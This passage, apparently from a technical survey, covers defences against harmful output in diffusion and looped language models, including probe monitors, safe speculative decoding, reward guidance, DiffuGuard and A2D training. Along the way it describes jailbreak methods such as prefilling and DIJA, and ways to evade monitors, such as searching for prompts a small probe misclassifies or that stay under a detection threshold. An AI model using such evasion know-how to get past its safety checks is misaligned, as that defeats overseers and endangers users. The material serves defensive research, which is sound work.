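Part of this gain comes from having a larger probe. D²-Monitor beat the strongest of eight alternatives, some of which were larger probes without routing, by 1.4 to 3.5 points. It uses fewer than a million parameters on average. On LLaDA-8B-Instruct, training on hesitant examples and routing by hesitation each helped alone, and they helped more together.

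The result is weaker evidence about monitoring responses than it first appears, because the labels in all these datasets describe the prompt. The probe therefore uses activations from the response to judge the request. It also gives its verdict after the last pass, when the response is complete. The experiments don't test whether D²-Monitor would detect a harmful answer to a harmless request, or how early it could stop one.

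The third dataset, OpenAI-Moderation, tested transfer. D²-Monitor, trained on WildGuardMix, scored 66.8 to 70.5 on OpenAI-Moderation and 71.6 to 75.3 on ToxicChat. Llama-Guard-3-1B, a small text classifier fine-tuned on the same data, scored 74.5 and 80.4. Liu and colleagues report that the scores of every probe they tried dropped sharply on unfamiliar data. They also point out that an attacker could look for prompts that the small probe misclassifies with high confidence, since these would never reach the larger one.

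### Detecting a harmful request before the first token

*Beyond the Prompt* (Hazimeh, Abdelraheem et al., 2026) tested whether activations from the response can help judge a prompt before the model writes any of the response. It used masked diffusion models, whose first pass computes activations for every masked position in the response. These activations already depend on the prompt and reflect a first guess at the whole answer. A left-to-right model has no equivalent, because before it writes anything it has only the state that predicts the first token.

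Their detector, ReFuse, runs the model twice, once on the prompt alone and once on the prompt followed by masks. It averages the final layer's activations over the prompt in the first run and over the masks in the second, and gives each average to its own linear probe. It then combines the two probes' scores:

$$s(x)=\lambda\,p_P(x)+(1-\lambda)\,p_R(x),$$

where $p_P$ is the score from the prompt and $p_R$ the score from the masked response. If $s(x)$ reaches a threshold, the model refuses. Otherwise it generates the response as usual.

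Across nine sets of harmful requests and attacks, unprotected LLaDA-8B gave a harmful answer 63.3% of the time. DiffuGuard, which intervenes during decoding, reduced this to 46.1%. The prompt probe alone reduced it to 11.3%, the response probe alone to about 11.6%, and the two combined to 3.3%. The combination works because the probes miss different attacks. On one attack designed for diffusion models, the prompt probe let 63.4% through and the response probe 6.3%. When an attack used another model to reword requests, the prompt probe let 1.7% through and the response probe 30%.

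ReFuse did much less for Dream, which started out as an autoregressive model. It cut the average attack success rate from 44.3% to 13.2%, barely better than the 13.9% from adding a safety reminder to the prompt, and one attack still worked 87% of the time. Hazimeh and colleagues' response probe, used by itself, also did poorly on Dream, at 32.4%. The experiment doesn't show whether Dream's autoregressive origins caused these weaker results, because the models differ in many other ways.

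False alarms were rare on ordinary science, maths and coding questions, of which LLaDA refused 0.7%. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, refusals rose from 12.2% to 15.6%.

ReFuse finishes before there is any text, so it needs neither a readable prefix nor final tokens, but it can classify only the request. If a model generates a long response in blocks, ReFuse would have masks for the first block at most. A conversation can also turn harmful later, such as when an agent reads a web page with hidden instructions. DiffusionGemma would need its own version of ReFuse, because it starts from random tokens and the first pass would mix their meanings into the activations. ReFuse could be a good first check, but a provider would still want to check the finished canvases.

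### Looped models

Text classifiers don't have these problems on looped models. Ouro and Huginn write one token at a time without revising earlier ones, so the 600-token response again has 600 decision points. The response classifier from Constitutional Classifiers, Qwen3Guard-Stream, StreamGuard and SentGuard read only text and would work without modification.

A probe on a looped model has to specify which loop it reads, as well as which layer and token position. The last token is still the right position because attention is causal, but each layer runs several times for that token. In the larger Ouro model, a token can have 192 sets of activations, instead of the 48 it would have if each layer ran once.

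A probe could read the activations from all four loops. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives some reason to do this, because its probe got steadily worse as Cunningham and colleagues removed layers. Four times 377,000 operations is still a tiny fraction of the computation a separate classifier needs. But the number of loops can change. Ouro can stop processing an easy token after two loops, which would leave the probe without activations from the other two. If a provider ran the model with eight loops, half of the activations would come from loops that the probe had never been trained on.

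A probe that reads only the last loop can stay small, but the last loop might be the second for one token and the fourth for the next. The same layer may represent the same idea differently in those two loops, so a probe trained on one could misclassify activations from the other. A developer could train a separate probe for each loop, or train one probe on activations from all of them, with the loop number as an extra input. Either way, the training data should cover every number of loops the provider plans to use.

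A probe could also use the loops as D²-Monitor uses its passes, scoring each one and sending a token to a larger probe if the scores stay near the boundary. Four loops would give far fewer scores than dozens of denoising steps, so the idea looks more promising for Huginn, which can run 32 or more loops. In continuous-thought models, a probe can still read the last position, and it is the only one of these monitors that can work during the hidden steps, because those steps produce no text.

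## Filtering and steering drafts during decoding

A streaming classifier can stop a dangerous response but can't make the model write a better one. Other safety methods act earlier, before the sampler accepts the next piece of text. They change which proposed pieces the sampler accepts or the probabilities it draws them from.

### The acceptance rule

In speculative decoding, the large target model checks the small draft model's tokens with a rule from Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*. If the draft model gave a token probability $q$ and the target model gives it $p$, the sampler accepts it with probability

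$$\min\left(1,\frac{p}{q}\right).$$

After the first rejection, the sampler drops the rest of the draft and draws a replacement with probability proportional to $\max(0,\,p-q)$.

Suppose a user asks for something dangerous and the draft model proposes "I can help with":

| Draft token | Draft probability $q$ | Target probability $p$ | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1 |
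| can | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| help | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| with | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1 |

Suppose also that the only alternative to "can" is "cannot", with a draft probability of 0.2 and a target probability of 0.8. If the sampler rejects "can", it always replaces it with "cannot", because $p-q$ is positive only for that word. The sampler therefore writes "can" with probability 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, the same as the target model.

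In 75% of rounds, the result is "I cannot". In 5%, the sampler accepts the tokens before "help" and replaces "help". In the other 20%, it accepts all four draft tokens, and the same pass of the target model supplies a fifth. The average is 2.65 tokens per pass.

The sampler discards "help with", even though the words would still make sense after "I cannot", because the target model calculated their probabilities with "can" before them. The rule therefore depends on a fixed order and on tokens staying unchanged once accepted, since changing "can" later would invalidate every check that followed it.

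### Looser rules cost safety first

The exact rule doesn't change how safe a model is. But providers can gain speed by accepting some tokens that the rule would reject. One method adds a constant to the ratio, so the chance of acceptance becomes $\min(1,\,p/q+\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon=0.3$, the sampler in the example accepts "can" 55% of the time, and the word appears in 44% of responses instead of 20%.

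Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, tested six loosened rules and measured how much of the target model's advantage over the draft model was kept. For example, their 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 target resisted 89.5% of jailbreaks and its small draft model 19.5%, so a combined system that resisted 72% would keep three quarters of the advantage.

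On average, the Qwen pair kept about 90% of the advantage in coding and maths but only 74% against jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model reads. A Llama pair kept 87% and 72%. These measurements are noisy, since the exact rule should keep 100% but scored between 91% and 102%. But the gap between safety and usefulness is larger than that noise, and a developer who tested only coding and maths would miss it.

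To explain the gap, Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on how far the average score on a task can move:

$$\left|\Delta\,\text{score}\right|\le\sum_t \mathrm{TV}_t\cdot I_t.$$

$\mathrm{TV}_t$ measures how much the loose rule shifts the token probabilities at position $t$, and $I_t$ is the most that one token there can change the expected score. In safety tests, both are concentrated in the first few tokens, where a model usually starts to refuse or comply. In maths and coding, a mistake anywhere can spoil the answer, so $I_t$ is spread more evenly.

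Their remedy, SecureSD, applies the exact rule to the first few tokens and the loose rule to the rest. Applying the exact rule to just the first token restored 27 percentage points of the Qwen pair's lost advantage against jailbreaks. The Llama pair regained only 4 points that way, but 32 when the exact rule covered the first four tokens. Speed barely changed in either case.

SecureSD works because left-to-right models choose the first tokens of a response first. LLaDA, a diffusion model, may not settle the first word until near the end of sampling, so a diffusion version of SecureSD would have to be strict in the first passes rather than at the first positions.

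### Safety experts and reward checks

The small model can also be the safer of the two. Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, fine-tuned the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama to break off a harmful response even after it had begun. TinyLlama drafts tokens for a larger model, and the sampler draws from a mixture of the two models' probabilities:

$$P_{\text{large}}+\alpha\,(P_{\text{small}}-P_{\text{large}}).$$

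In its normal mode, the method sets $\alpha$ to 0.3 and mostly samples from tokens that both models rank highly. In its protective mode, it sets $\alpha$ to 0.8 and a token qualifies if either model ranks it highly, so the small model can introduce a refusal that the large model gives a low probability. If the large model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.7 and the small model gives it 0.1, the token's score before rescaling is 0.52 in the normal mode and 0.22 in the protective mode.

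The method chooses the mode by counting how many of the small model's drafted tokens the large model accepts. Both models tend to answer harmless requests, so most drafted tokens are accepted. On a harmful request, the small model tends to refuse while a jailbroken large model complies, so the acceptance rate drops. Speculative decoding provides this warning signal with almost no extra computation.

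Wang and colleagues tested the method against prefilling attacks, in which the attacker writes the opening of the harmful answer and lets the model continue. With a 10-token opening, the attack's success rate fell from 33.0% to 3.6% on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and from 68.2% to 10.9% on Vicuna. Generation was also 11% faster per token on the same Llama 2 model and 29% faster on the 13-billion-parameter version. But the larger model's maths score dropped from 32.3% to 26.5% because a weak model now influenced every answer. These are old models, and the method has not yet been shown to let a tiny expert steer a much stronger model without a larger loss in performance.

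*Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2025) replaces the comparison of probabilities with a reward score. The draft model writes a whole reasoning step, and a process reward model, trained to judge intermediate steps, scores it. If the score reaches a threshold, the step stays. Otherwise, the target model writes that step. On maths and science problems, this method used up to 4.4 times less computation than the target model alone.

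The experiments measured accuracy, not safety. A developer could use a safety score instead of the reward, but the algorithm would still accept the target model's replacement without scoring it. A jailbreak that works on both models would therefore succeed. A safety version would have to score the replacement too, and return a refusal if both the draft and the replacement fail.

### Steering by expected reward

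Reward-guided decoding needs no second language model. It uses a value function, which scores an opening by the expected reward of the finished response, much as StreamGuard scores one by expected harm. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, define the value of an opening $y_{\le t}$ after a prompt $x$ as

$$V(x,y_{\le t})=\mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x,y)\mid y_{\le t}\,\right],$$

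where $r$ is the reward for a complete response $y$, and the average covers all the ways the unmodified model might continue. The sampler then reweights each candidate $z$ for the next token:

$$\pi(z\mid x,y_{\le t})\;\propto\;p(z\mid x,y_{\le t})\,e^{\lambda V(x,\,y_{\le t},\,z)}.$$

A larger $\lambda$ steers more strongly. Mudgal and colleagues prove that this formula gives the best tradeoff between raising the expected reward and staying close to the original next-token probabilities.

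Suppose the reward is 1 for a safe response and 0 for a harmful one. The model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6 and "Sorry" 0.4. Responses that begin with "Sure" are safe 20% of the time, and those with "Sorry" 90% of the time. With $\lambda=3$, the weights are $0.6\,e^{0.6}\approx1.09$ and $0.4\,e^{2.7}\approx5.95$, so the probability of "Sure" falls from 60% to about 16%.

The formula needs a readable prefix because the value function takes an opening as input. The tokens in that prefix must also be final, because the average covers only responses that keep the opening. If the model could later overwrite "Sorry", the 90% figure would no longer describe what happens after the sampler chooses that word.

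Training also assumes that text grows only at the end. The simplest method labels every opening of a response with the reward for the whole response. Another uses the fact that an opening's value equals the average value of the openings one token longer, which lets developers train on responses that the model didn't write.

Reward scores for partial responses are imperfect even when text is generated left to right. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (2024) saves computation by abandoning responses whose early reward is low, but it notes that early and final rewards probably agree better on some prompts than on others. Steering every token is also slow, because many methods must query the reward model for each candidate token (*Sailing by the Stars*, 2025).

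A version that needs less computation draws several candidate blocks, keeps the one with the highest value and continues from there. Mudgal and colleagues found that this matched the reward from choosing among complete responses while using up to ten times fewer candidates. It should also suit DiffusionGemma, since a provider could generate four versions of the next canvas and keep the best. An existing value function could score each finished canvas because it extends an ordinary opening. This would take about four times the computation, and the provider could steer only once every 256 tokens.

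### Steering an unfinished canvas

Guidance inside a canvas has to deal with positions that don't contain a word yet. A reward model reads a vector for each token, and *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) constructs one for each masked position:

$$e=e_{\text{soft}}+w\,(e_{\text{hard}}-e_{\text{soft}}),\qquad w=\frac{H(q)}{\log K}.$$

Here $e_{\text{soft}}$ is the average of the candidate tokens' vectors, weighted by probability, and $e_{\text{hard}}$ is the vector of one sampled token. $H(q)$ is the entropy of the prediction, and dividing it by $\log K$ makes $w$ range from 0 when the prediction is certain to 1 when it is completely uncertain. One or more times in every pass, the method calculates which changes to the predictions would raise the reward and adjusts all the masked positions at once.

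The weighting matters because the reward model was never trained on averages of very different words, such as the vector halfway between "York" and "Angeles". An uncertain position should therefore contribute a real token instead. But the sampler draws those tokens independently, so the reward model may score "New Angeles", a mix of "New York" and "Los Angeles".

This guidance takes a lot of compute, since each pass runs the diffusion model and then works backwards through the reward model. *FastGuide* (Thaker, MacDonald and Vidal, 2026) calculates the guidance once per step and reuses it for several tokens. Within the step, it brings back some sequential generation by revealing the tokens one at a time and updating the predictions after each, postponing any token that no longer looks likely. This is up to 4.4 times faster than guiding each token separately, with similar quality.

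Another approach runs several canvases in parallel and copies the promising ones. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Refinement* (2025) aims for the distribution

$$p^*(x_0\mid c)\;\propto\;p_\theta(x_0\mid c)\,e^{r(c,x_0)/\beta},$$

where $c$ is the prompt, $x_0$ a finished response, and a smaller $\beta$ gives the reward more influence. It starts with $k$ fully masked canvases. As they fill in, it estimates each one's reward and resamples, so good canvases multiply and bad ones disappear. If four canvases have estimated rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 at the first resampling and $\beta$ is 0.25, each of the four new places goes to the best canvas with probability 69% and to the worst with probability 3%. This needs no fixed order, but an early misjudgement can eliminate the canvas that would have produced the best response.

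### DiffuGuard

A masked diffusion sampler can also turn suspicious words back into masks and fill them in again using the text on both sides, a correction with no direct equivalent in left-to-right generation. *DiffuGuard* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2025) combines this with a change to how the sampler chooses tokens.

The change addresses a weakness in keeping the most confident predictions first. During a jailbreak, words of refusal and words of compliance can both be likely at different positions, and the compliant ones often win. Choosing at random made LLaDA a little safer but cut its score on grade-school maths from 74.7% to 63.9%. DiffuGuard therefore adds randomness that fades away. In pass $n$ of $N$, it ranks each prediction by

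$$(1-\alpha_n)\,c_i+\alpha_n R_i,\qquad \alpha_n=\alpha_0\left(1-\frac{n-1}{N-1}\right),$$

where $c_i$ is the model's confidence and $R_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose a compliant word has confidence 0.9, a refusing word has 0.7, and the sampler has room for one. With LLaDA's setting of $\alpha_0=0.3$, the refusing word wins about 14% of the time in the first pass. By the halfway point it can't win at all. Like SecureSD, DiffuGuard concentrates its effort on the earliest decisions, but here "earliest" refers to passes instead of positions.

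The correction has three steps:

1. The system runs the model on the user's underlying request without the attacker's added wording, and compares the average activations with those for the full prompt. A cosine distance above 0.1 suggests a jailbreak.
2. It masks 90% of the first block again, choosing the positions at random.
3. The model refills them in eight extra passes and may not reuse the old token at any of those positions.

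The table gives the average success rate of six attacks. The last column adds a safety reminder to the prompt.

| Model | No defence | DiffuGuard | DiffuGuard and reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 47.1% | 31.1% | 17.5% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 46.7% | 32.0% | 13.4% |
| Dream-7B | 34.9% | 7.6% | 9.4% |
| MMaDA-8B | 62.7% | 40.4% | 18.3% |

DiffuGuard's headline result, a fall in attack success rate from 47.9% to 14.7%, comes from combining it with the reminder. DiffuGuard alone lowers the rate to 27.8%, and the reminder alone lowers it to about 33%. Maths scores dropped by 3.0 points on LLaDA and 1.1 on Dream. Li and colleagues call the effect on speed negligible. Flagged responses need eight passes on top of the usual 64, an increase of one eighth, and other responses need no extra passes.

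Most of DiffuGuard's benefit against attacks built for diffusion models comes from masking and refilling. One such attack, DIJA, gives the model a partly written harmful answer with blanks to fill in. It succeeded against LLaDA 98.7% of the time without a defence, 51.9% with the full DiffuGuard and 98.1% with only DiffuGuard's fading randomness.

Other researchers' tests of DiffuGuard are less encouraging overall. Hazimeh and colleagues measured a drop on LLaDA similar in size to the original, using the published settings without tuning them to their attacks. But Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, found a smaller improvement on LLaDA, from 41.4% to 33.5%, and much worse results on Dream, from 18.5% to 42.2%. DiffuGuard is also vulnerable to attackers who know how it works. When Li and colleagues used another model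 to search for prompts that stayed under the detection threshold, one attack's success rate rose from 24.4% to 65.6% on LLaDA and from 37.3% to 84.6% on Dream, even with the reminder in place.

### Local repairs and early scores

In principle, refilling could preserve a lot of good text. If 20 bad tokens begin at position 200 of a 600-token response, a left-to-right model has to throw away everything from position 200 onwards, while a masked diffusion model could replace only those 20 tokens.

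Experiments so far don't show that masking and refilling part of a draft works for safety. When DiffuGuard masked 75% of LLaDA's response, an attack called PAD still succeeded 88.1% of the time, and the rate fell to 30.8% only when it masked 95%. The remaining text apparently steers the refill back towards the same answer. DiffuGuard also treated the entire 128-token response as one block, so there was no later text to preserve. Refilling 115 tokens in eight passes means choosing about 14 at a time, compared with two in normal generation, which makes clashes between independently chosen words more likely.

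Lee and colleagues found that the prompt can also lead the model back to harmful output. Their method checks the first 32 tokens with a small classifier. If it detects harm, the system masks those tokens and 80% of the prompt, then regenerates the text while pushing the model's activations towards refusal. This lowered DIJA's success rate on LLaDA from 85.5% to 63.4%. Without masking the prompt, the rate fell only to 82.0%. Masking most of a prompt is crude, and it would be a poor response to a harmless request that the classifier flagged by mistake.

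DiffusionGemma could repair text only on its current canvas. To fix an earlier canvas, a provider would have to discard all the later ones, as with a left-to-right model.

Diffusion also makes it harder to judge text early, because whether a half-filled draft is harmful can depend on what fills the gaps. A system can average the rewards of several completions, but quick completions may be nonsense, while careful ones take almost as much computation as finishing the response. Averages over few completions are also imprecise. If 30% of completions are harmful, an estimate of that rate from four completions has a standard error of 23 percentage points, and one from 16 has a standard error of 11.

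There is only indirect evidence that scores on half-filled text are noisier. Lee and colleagues measured how closely LLaDA's activations matched a pattern associated with harm, and found that the signal was weak in early passes and strengthened later. *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* (2026) reports that denoising tends to suppress unsafe text, so some drafts that look bad early may recover without intervention.

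Waiting for a clearer signal can make the check less effective. When Lee and colleagues moved their check from a quarter of the way through generation to the end, DIJA's success rate rose from 59.3% to 76%. Checking after every block instead of once lowered the rate from 59.3% to 52.6%, but raised the extra computation from 19.5% to 39.4%.

### Looped models

Looped models can use the left-to-right methods unchanged. The acceptance rule needs only two next-token distributions, and Leviathan and colleagues' guarantee holds for any draft model. A looped model could draft for itself by running fewer loops, then check the draft with the full number. The checking pass must use the same loop settings that the provider would use without drafting and, for Huginn, the same starting vector.

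Speculative safety-aware decoding and reward-guided decoding work for the same reason. A value function predicts how a particular model will continue, so it may need retraining if the provider changes the number of loops. This may not matter much, since Mudgal and colleagues successfully used a value function with a base model it hadn't been trained for.

In continuous-thought models, these methods apply only to written text. The latent phase produces no token probabilities to compare or reweight, so a harmful plan may form before the sampler has any tokens to reject.

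## Refusal training and the first tokens of a response

SecureSD can restrict its exact checks to the first few tokens because those tokens usually determine whether a safety-trained model refuses. This results from refusal training, in which developers show a model harmful requests paired with refusals, or reward it for refusing, until refusals become likely. In a left-to-right model, this training mostly has to change the opening of the response, because even a model with no safety training will usually finish a refusal that begins "I cannot help with".

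### Safety a few tokens deep

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports tests on the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, which had no safety training. Given 330 harmful instructions, Llama produced harmful answers 68.6% of the time and Gemma 85.4%. When the researchers fixed the opening words as "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. The safety-trained Llama 2 began 96.1% of its responses to the same instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on its own.

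Qi and colleagues then measured how much safety training had changed the models' predictions at each position. They took a harmful answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ and computed the KL divergence between the aligned (safety-trained) model and the base model at every token:

$$D_k=\sum_v \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}.$$

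The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and $y_{<k}$ is the harmful answer up to position $k$. The divergence is zero if the two models make identical predictions. Suppose the base model opens with "Sure" 80% of the time and "Sorry" 20%, while the aligned model opens with them 10% and 90% of the time. The divergence is then about 1.15. Further into the harmful answer, if one model splits two candidate words 50–50 and the other splits them 55–45, the divergence is only 0.005.

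For both Llama and Gemma, the aligned model's predictions diverged from the base model's much more over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than over the later ones. Deep into the answer, the two models predicted nearly the same next tokens. Qi and colleagues called this *shallow safety alignment*.

By the chain rule, the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, so training can make a harmful answer unlikely by changing only the first few. If training cuts the probability of the first token from 0.8 to 0.001, the whole harmful answer becomes 800 times less likely even if no other probability changes. The usual example responses don't correct this, because people don't write half a harmful answer and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores responses that the model generates, and once those reliably open with a refusal, training hardly ever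 reaches the later part of a harmful answer.

### Why the later tokens change so little

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, traced the effect to the size of the training updates. With the ordinary next-token loss, the update to the correct token's score is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. The factor is 0.9 for a refusing first word that the base model gives a probability of 0.1, but 0.05 for the next word of a half-written refusal if the model gives that word a probability of 0.95.

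Lyu and colleagues prove that if the base model is nearly certain of every token after some point, training barely changes its predictions beyond that point. The proof covers both imitation of example refusals and preference optimisation. Their measurements support a weaker version of the assumption. On Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the actual next token rose sharply after the opening but levelled off at around 0.5, which leaves the update at about half its maximum size, still a large amount. Some of that update only teaches the model to prefer one harmless synonym over another, but the theorem better explains why training favours the opening than why the rest barely changes.

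This explanation depends on tokens being predicted in a fixed order. In left-to-right training, the model always predicts the tenth token of a refusal with the first nine as context, so it never has to learn to refuse from that position without them.

### Deeper refusals since 2024

Qi and colleagues tried to break this pattern with *recovery examples*, in which a harmful answer switches abruptly to a refusal. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on 256 triplets of a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time the refusal came at the start, and otherwise it came after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. Retraining increased the model's divergence from the base model at later token positions. When a response started with ten tokens of a harmful answer, the original model gave a harmful response in 51.5% of cases and the retrained model in 2.9%. The retrained model's win rate on a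 test of general helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" also uses this shallowness to protect a model during later fine-tuning, by penalising changes to the first five tokens of its responses much more heavily than changes to later tokens. After ordinary fine-tuning on summaries of conversations, Llama 2's rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. With the penalty, it rose to only 3.2%, and the summaries were almost as good as those from ordinary fine-tuning.

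These models are now old, but researchers still study the problem. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes shallow alignment to weak training signals at later positions. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged form of preference training that raised the average suppression of unsafe text at positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's scale, across three models. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites work that found the safety mechanisms in Llama models to be concentrated in about 50 attention heads.

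A shallowly aligned model may still represent internally that a response is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting the tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's turn into the middle of a response. The activations at those tokens separated harmful from harmless text well, and the separation improved further into the response. The activations at ordinary response tokens separated the two much less clearly.

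The newest of these approaches, from *ShallowDefend* (2026), still concentrates the safety training in a few tokens, but the model uses them to write a short assessment and a decision before it responds. The divergence spreads across the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards. The method still depends on a fixed order because the decision has to come before the text it controls.

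### The same measurement on diffusion models

Masked diffusion training hides tokens at random, so the model can't always see the opening of a response when it predicts later tokens. Shallow alignment can still occur in a different form. If the noise level is uniform between 0 and 1, training hides every token of a 100-token refusal in only about one draw in 101. In nearly all the others, the visible part of the refusal helps the model infer the rest. The decision to refuse should therefore depend mainly on the first *passes* of generation, when almost nothing is visible.

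*A2D* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern. Jeung and colleagues compared two safety-trained models, LLaDA-Instruct and LLaDA-1.5, with the LLaDA base model on 150 harmful prompts. For each prompt, they started from a fully masked response, revealed a harmful answer written by the base model one token at a time, and measured the KL divergence at each position just before revealing it. The formula is the same as Qi and colleagues', except that the predictions depend on whichever positions are already filled instead of on everything to the left.

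They repeated this in three orders: left to right, by the model's confidence, and at random. In all three, the divergence was high in the earliest steps and then fell quickly. The random order is the most informative because LLaDA's confidence order tends to run roughly from left to right. Since the divergence also fell in the random order, the problem is not specific to the beginning of the sentence. After a few harmful tokens anywhere, the safety-trained models' predictions were close to the base model's again. Text already fixed around the open positions can therefore weaken a diffusion model's refusals.

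The measurement covers only the LLaDA family, and Dream's safety signal could fade differently, given its left-to-right origins.

### A2D's end-of-text signal

A2D, short for "any-order, any-step defense", trains a diffusion model to stop writing wherever it finds itself in the middle of harmful text. Jeung and colleagues applied it to models that had already had ordinary safety training, using 30,000 examples from a public dataset:

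1. They drew a prompt and a response, and masked the response at a random noise level, as in ordinary masked diffusion training.
2. If the response was harmful, the correct prediction at every masked position became the end-of-text token.
3. If the response was safe, the correct predictions were the original tokens. These examples included safe answers to harmful prompts, so the model could still write an ordinary refusal.

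In symbols, if $y_i$ is the original token at masked position $i$, the training target is

$$y_i^*=\begin{cases}\text{end-of-text} & \text{if the response is harmful,}\\ y_i & \text{if it is safe.}\end{cases}$$

At a noise level of 0.3, about 60 tokens of a 200-token harmful answer are masked and 140 stay visible. Ordinary training would teach the model to fill the masked positions with matching text, but A2D trains it to predict end-of-text at each of them. Because the noise level varies, the training examples range from nearly empty responses to nearly complete ones.

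This training does for diffusion models what recovery examples do for left-to-right models, but it doesn't require a fixed order or a readable prefix. A single end-of-text token can replace a harmful word at any position, while a refusal sentence needs a starting point and has to fit the words around it. The models already produce this token often because it also serves as padding. When Jeung and colleagues tried other tokens as the signal, including "the" and a symbol the model had never seen, safety improved by nearly as much, but scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, were lower: between 55.3 and 60.5, compared with 63.2 for end-of-text.

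The table gives the average success rate over five kinds of test, four of them jailbreaks and one a set of plain harmful requests:

| Model | Original | Ordinary refusal training | Preference optimisation | A2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 60.2% | 51.5% | 21.6% | 6.8% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 58.4% | 49.6% | 48.6% | 9.1% |
| Dream | 40.2% | 36.4% | 22.7% | 2.8% |

The comparison with ordinary refusal training is the most informative, because that training used harmful prompts from the same dataset and achieved little. Capability hardly changed. LLaDA's average fell from 66.6 to 66.2 on general tests and from 41.4 to 40.6 on maths and science, and rose from 32.6 to 35.0 on coding. Dream lost 0.8 points on general tests, 1.3 on maths and science, and none on coding.

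After A2D training, the divergence from the base model stayed high throughout generation in all three orders. The protection also held under five decoding orders, though not equally well. One automated jailbreak succeeded against LLaDA 22.5% of the time when the model wrote from left to right and 8.8% of the time from right to left. Disguised requests were harder to stop than openly harmful ones. When another model reworded requests and wrapped them in innocent-looking tasks, 16.7% succeeded against LLaDA and 22.1% against LLaDA-1.5.

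The evidence on unnecessary refusals is mixed. A2D caused no refusals on XSTest's harmless prompts. On 70 long prompts that sound harmful but aren't, the share LLaDA answered fell from 55.7% to 47.1% after A2D training, while the share LLaDA-1.5 answered rose from 45.7% to 54.3%. Each change amounts to only six responses.

### Stopping early

A2D makes the end-of-text token likely wherever harmful content appears, so a provider can use that token's probability as a warning signal without running a separate streaming classifier. Jeung and colleagues check this probability in the first pass, at the leftmost masked position. If it is above a threshold, the model stops before writing anything.

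A threshold of 0.9 made refusals 6 times faster on 520 harmful requests, and LLaDA-1.5 refused 1.6% of the XSTest prompts. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 made refusals 19.3 times faster but somewhat increased refusals of harmless prompts.

The choice of position matters because end-of-text is normal after a short answer. If the right answer is "okay", every position after the first should be end-of-text, so a monitor checking those positions would raise a false alarm. A high end-of-text probability at the leftmost position means that the model is about to write nothing.

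The signal can also rise later, when a response that starts out harmless turns harmful. The model then fills the remaining positions with end-of-text, which cuts the answer off. The user gets no explanation, and any harmful text before that point remains. A provider would still need to hold the response back until the model finished it, or replace the fragment with a refusal.

In *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models*, Yamabe and Sakuma (2026) train the model to refuse in words. They start it from partly generated responses that already contain harmful text and reward it for reaching a safe one. They report little effect on task performance. Their method is closer than A2D to Qi and colleagues' recovery examples, but A2D has the advantage of a simple target that needs no reward.

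### The case for the middle tokens

A2D trains every position equally, but in *Where to Start Alignment?*, Xie, Song and Luo (2025) argue that developers of diffusion models should concentrate on the middle of the response. Their method, MOSA, trains LLaDA to place a refusal somewhere between the 20th and 60th tokens.

For each harmful question, MOSA takes one refusal sentence and one harmful continuation, slides each across the 20–60 window, and records the highest log-probability that each achieves. The reward is the difference:

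$$R=\max_k \log p(s_{\text{safe}}\text{ at }k)-\max_k \log p(s_{\text{harmful}}\text{ at }k).$$

A penalty keeps the model's predictions close to its original ones. Each refusal ends with an end-of-text token, so even if the opening is harmful, the response should stop before it gets far. Training on 3,000 questions took about 12 minutes on two graphics cards.

Xie and colleagues also trained a version using the same procedure but rewarding the initial tokens. Across eight jailbreaks on one benchmark, the average success rate, as scored by their own judge, was 73% for the original LLaDA, 30% for the version trained on initial tokens and 7% for MOSA. This comparison is the most direct evidence that the position of the rewarded tokens matters. Maths, knowledge and coding scores fell by 0.5 to 2.4 points.

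They base their explanation on two measurements. In the first, they fixed short cooperative phrases at different places in the response and found that LLaDA's answers became more harmful the later the phrase appeared. In the second, they found that LLaDA fills a 128-token response almost from left to right, for both harmless and harmful prompts. Dream and a third model behaved similarly. They conclude that a prompt mainly influences the opening of the response, which leaves the middle for the developer to secure.

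### The case for the earliest steps

*Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) places the safety-critical region at the start of both the denoising process and the response. When LLaDA and Dream respond to harmful prompts, "sorry" and "can't" appear as top predictions mostly within the first 8% of denoising steps and the first 2–8% of token positions.

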